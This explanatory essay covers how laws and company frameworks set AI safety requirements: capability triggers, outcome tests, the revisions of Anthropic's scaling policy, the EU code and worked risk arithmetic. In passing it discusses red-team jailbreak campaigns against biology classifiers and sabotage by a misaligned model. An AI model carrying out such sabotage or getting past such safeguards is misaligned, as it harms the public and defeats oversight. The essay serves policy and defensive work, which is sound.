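Different requirements within a single law may need different approaches. A drafter can write a precise duty to report an incident within 72 hours, because regulators already know what they want and can easily check it. But if a statute listed the exact phrases a biology classifier must block, the list would soon be out of date and the classifier would block many students. It makes more sense for the developer to write the classifier's rules, working biologists to write requests that it must allow, and the regulator to approve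 the test. The legislature or regulator should set the acceptable level of harm, because a developer that sets its own limit has an interest in setting it high.

Schuett and colleagues base their advice to start with principles and add rules later, while urgently building up regulators' expertise, on seven assumptions:

- Frontier AI risks are poorly understood and change rapidly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
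- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.

If some of these are wrong, more specific rules may be better. The evidence on biology supports the first three, because Anthropic couldn't draw a precise line at launch but improved it within weeks. The fourth and fifth explain why broad principles need close supervision. Without that supervision, a company can interpret "safe" in its own favour, and a regulator may not know enough to object.

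There is more reason to doubt the last assumption now than there was in 2024. A large developer may survive a sudden suspension, but its customers may have built products or security systems around the model, and a smaller developer may not have another model to sell. Regulators can keep the safety standard broad while making the procedure specific. For example, the law could state who may order a suspension, what evidence they must give the developer, how soon an independent test must follow, and when the order expires if nobody renews it.

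## Combining a capability trigger with an outcome test

Strict safeguards are wasted on a model that couldn't help anyone do serious harm. An if-then commitment avoids that waste by requiring them only once a model reaches a stated level of ability. The safeguards must then meet a stated standard of protection before the developer goes ahead. Until the model reaches that level, the developer doesn't have to forecast how many people might misuse it.

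Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) combines a capability trigger with an outcome test in its entry for known types of chemical and biological weapon. The trigger is a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The policy allows models to have this ability, but the outcome test then applies. The developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using its products or by stealing the weights.

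The "then" half doesn't have to mention the harm itself. For the same trigger, a drafter could write any of these:

- **Measure:** The developer must run a classifier on every biology request.
- **Standard of protection:** Independent testers must fail to get past the safeguards in a stated number of attempts.
- **Limit on harm:** Release must not raise the yearly chance of an attack by more than a stated amount.

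An assessor can test a standard of protection directly, but someone still has to show that a system meeting the standard will keep the harm below an acceptable level.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Over time, Anthropic has changed the policy's capability trigger, its outcome test, and what happens if the safeguards aren't ready.

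| Version | If | Then | If the safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests named in advance show the ability | Anthropic adds a detailed list of safeguards | It pauses, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Anthropic can't show that the model is far enough below the threshold | Safeguards meet a stated standard, with more freedom over the means | It pauses, unless a rival is passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
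| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic judges that a threshold has been crossed | It follows its own plans, and recommends a "strong argument" for the whole industry | It promises to delay only in limited circumstances |

In version 1.0, Anthropic grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what such capable models would need.

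The testing rules were also specific, and Anthropic didn't fully keep to them. In a review published on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and in one subject the tests weren't designed to establish the safety buffer the policy called for. Anthropic judged these lapses to pose minimal risk. In version 2.0 it extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer, which it didn't know how to measure reliably.

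Version 2.0 also made the safeguard requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", according to the changelog. For a drafter, the change to the trigger was more important. Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so unclear test results counted against releasing the model without stronger safeguards.

Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. That same month, in version 2.2, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee. The argument is sensible, but a company that writes its own standard can also narrow that standard just as it takes effect.

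### Why the thresholds proved ambiguous

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade other companies and governments to act. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models clearly approached some thresholds, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed them.

Biology was its main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

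The same thing happened with AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment if the model crossed that threshold. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped this requirement.

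Ambiguity does less damage when the safeguards are practical to build. Anthropic wasn't certain that its models needed ASL-3 protections, but it could build them at a reasonable cost and did so as a precaution. It expects the safeguards for later levels to be harder to build, and cites a RAND report that calls the highest of five security levels, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". A company that has to stop work once it admits that its model has crossed a capability threshold has a strong reason to keep finding the evidence inconclusive.

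Anthropic also blamed slow government action and competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some readers of his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

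### What Risk Reports added

Version 3.0 replaced detailed safeguards for future levels with Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and some internal ones, whereas a system card describes one model at its release. The report estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk.

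Anthropic must state the absolute risk even if rival models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it grades itself on but doesn't promise to meet. One goal was to build a method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. The test compared an automated system with the bounties run on Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The goal was specific enough for an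 outsider with the data to check.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assess the rewritten policy for the research organisation GovAI, though the views are their own. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have alarmed governments in a way that a published report won't.

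They became more positive on closer reading. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and leaving the promise in place while relying on its exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its models added, so they preferred an open change of policy. They also liked the coverage of internal models and noted that Anthropic hadn't weakened any existing safeguards.

They still have substantial reservations. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Independent review is compulsory only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and information needed to judge the risk has been removed from the public report. (A later revision lets the Trust ask for a review at other times.) Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made binding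 promises that would have been easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

Zvi is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He concludes that it depends on trust, because Anthropic can decide what counts as a strong argument and can change the text at any time.

The list of hazards has gaps too. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 no longer mentioned radiological and nuclear weapons or cyber operations, which had been under assessment but never had a formal threshold. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyber risks out of its core threats. The June export order followed a cyber jailbreak. Anthropic revised the policy eight days after the government lifted the order, but still didn't add a cyber threshold.

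Anthropic's argument about competition is a reason for one company not to bind itself alone, but not a reason to oppose an if-then law that would bind its rivals too. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that starts with compulsory risk assessments. Regulators could then block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur).

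### A threshold met by forecast

A capability trigger can be hard to write. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, having revised the definition twice since February. One version left readers unsure whether "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic wrote in July that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

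Under the July wording, a company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress becomes twice as fast as before, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the change and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one, and progress compounds. If improvements in computing and algorithms normally multiply a developer's effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

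A company can meet this test based on what it "observes or expects". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

Using a forecast makes sense here because by the time benchmarks show that progress has doubled, the research behind it is already months old. But a forecast is harder for an outsider to check. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures for July that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, and most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic kept its forecasts for later models, among other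 material, out of METR's public assessment.

It is also unclear how much the announcement triggers. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment, but it had already set most of these goals. Compulsory outside review depends on whether a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says its newest released model hasn't. The promise to delay development applies if Anthropic is clearly ahead of every rival, or if its rivals have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't matched.

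Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work. It described this as a precaution not prompted by any security incident. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering another revision of the RSP to keep people in control of how it develops models.

A drafter can avoid some of this trouble with an earlier trigger that is easier to measure, as Anthropic suggests in the policy. For example, outside review could begin once AI systems run a stated share of a company's experiments without human direction. The share wouldn't measure danger very well, but it would only be used to decide when someone should look more closely.

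### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU's Code

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, OpenAI can release a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous capability only if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards during development.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels so that the company has time to prepare. Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, a company body must approve a safety case before general release. Both frameworks cover cyberattacks, unlike Anthropic's RSP. Neither sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so each company decides what "sufficiently" and "adequate" mean.

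Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to set out this reasoning so that the European Commission's AI Office can examine it. A company must define measurable tiers of risk for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has to base the tiers on what a model can do, but may also use the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

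The risk from a model that reaches a tier may still be acceptable. Suppose a company's second biology tier covers models that help novices complete difficult laboratory protocols, and its new model reaches that tier. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and why that method works. It then applies the method to the model with its safeguards in place, leaving a safety margin for weak tests, changes in how people use the model, and safeguards that work less well than expected. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold the model back, then reassess it.

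The Code combines a capability tier with an outcome decision, but each company sets both. Two companies could put the same model in different tiers, or accept different risks at the same tier. The AI Office can ask companies to justify their choices, and could do so more effectively if they had to show how they derived each tier from a limit on harm.

### Deriving a capability limit from a risk limit

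All the numbers in this example are invented. A regulator decides that a model may add at most 0.0001 catastrophes a year, or one every 10,000 years. Each year 100 people attempt an attack. Each person has a 0.000001 chance of success without the model and 0.00001 with it.

Without safeguards, the added risk is the number of attackers times the increase in each one's chance:

100 × (0.00001 − 0.000001) = 0.0009 a year

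This is nine times the limit. The developer can fix the problem with safeguards or with a less helpful model. If it uses safeguards, they must stop this share of attackers from getting the model's help:

1 − 0.0001/0.0009 ≈ 89%

If it changes the model, the highest permitted success rate for an attacker who uses it is

0.000001 + 0.0001/100 = 0.000002

The model may therefore double an attacker's chance of success, but not multiply it by ten.

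If there are 1,000 attackers instead of 100, the added risk is 0.009. Either the safeguards must then stop about 99% of attackers from getting help, or the success rate with the model must be no higher than 0.0000011.

| Attackers a year | Added risk without safeguards | Attackers whom safeguards must stop from getting help | Highest success rate with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00009 | None | 0.000011 |
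| 100 | 0.0009 | About 89% | 0.000002 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | About 99% | 0.0000011 |

With ten attackers, the developer could release the model without safeguards, but with 1,000, the model could improve an attacker's chance by only a tenth. The two success rates are as uncertain as the number of attackers. If both were ten times higher, the safeguards would be affected in the same way as if there were ten times as many attackers.

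No trial can measure a success rate of two in a million, so the regulator must convert the limit into one that a trial can test. Suppose the model helps with only one laboratory step, 10% of novices complete that step without it, and the rest of the attack stays equally hard. With 100 attackers, the limit allows the model to raise the success rate at that step from 10% to 20%. By the earlier calculation, a trial to rule out a larger rise needs about 110 people in each group. With 1,000 attackers, the permitted rise is one percentage point, and each group needs about 11,100 people.

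Testing the safeguards would be much easier than running a trial with over 22,000 volunteers. By the earlier 3/n rule, about 27 attempts would all have to fail to show that at most 11% of attackers get through, and about 270 to show that at most 1.1% do. Each attempt should be a whole campaign by a different tester, because a real attacker can try many prompts. The testers also have to be as skilled and persistent as the attackers, and 270 of them would be expensive.

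A regulator who can't rule out 1,000 attackers should therefore assume that a capable model has crossed the trigger, and put most of the testing effort into the safeguards. For a closed model, the rule might read:

> The developer may offer the model only with safeguards that independent testers have failed to defeat in 270 separate campaigns, unless the developer shows that the model raises novices' success at the stated protocol by less than one percentage point.

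### Choosing a requirement

A drafter can choose between the forms by working through four steps.

1. **Identify the hazard.** If the harm is common and people can repair each case, as with most phishing, limit the losses and use incident records to check them. If one event could kill thousands, the rule has to apply before release. If the danger is the model's own behaviour, require a safety case and let outsiders judge it.
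2. **Find out whether people will be able to download the weights.** If they will, don't count refusals, filters or account checks as protection. Require the model to pass a capability test after retraining, or to meet the risk limit on the assumption that attackers have removed its safeguards.
3. **Ask whether the developer can separate the ability from legitimate skill.** If the ability depends on specific facts, it is reasonable to require removal, as long as the rule exists before pretraining. If it grows out of general skill, as finding software flaws did in Opus 5, leave it in a closed model. Use a trigger, tested safeguards and a limit on false positives.
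4. **Calculate the risk at both ends of the plausible range.** If the model passes at both ends, a direct limit on harm can work. If it passes at only one end, the regulator should choose the cautious figure, publish it, turn it into a test and set a date to review it. If nobody can even suggest a range, use a fixed trigger and a fixed standard of protection.

Applied to six cases, the steps give these results:

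| Hazard | Weights | Separable from legitimate skill? | Quality of risk estimates | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Open or closed | No | Fairly good, because there are many incidents | A limit on losses, with most defences outside the model |
| Help with biological weapons | Open | Partly | Poor | Removal, tested by retraining |
| Help with biological weapons | Closed | Partly | Poor | A capability trigger, then tested safeguards |
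| Writing exploits | Closed | No | Moderate | A trigger, tested safeguards and access for verified defenders |
| Writing exploits | Open | No | Moderate | No release above the trigger, unless equally capable models are already free to download |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Closed | No | Very poor | A trigger based on the model's autonomy and access, then a safety case |

Open-weight models that can write exploits are the hardest case, because neither removing that capability nor adding safeguards is workable. The regulator has to choose between holding back a useful model and accepting that attackers will have it. It could delay the release until defenders have used the model to find and fix the most serious flaws, but it would need to set that condition in advance so that the delay doesn't become permanent.
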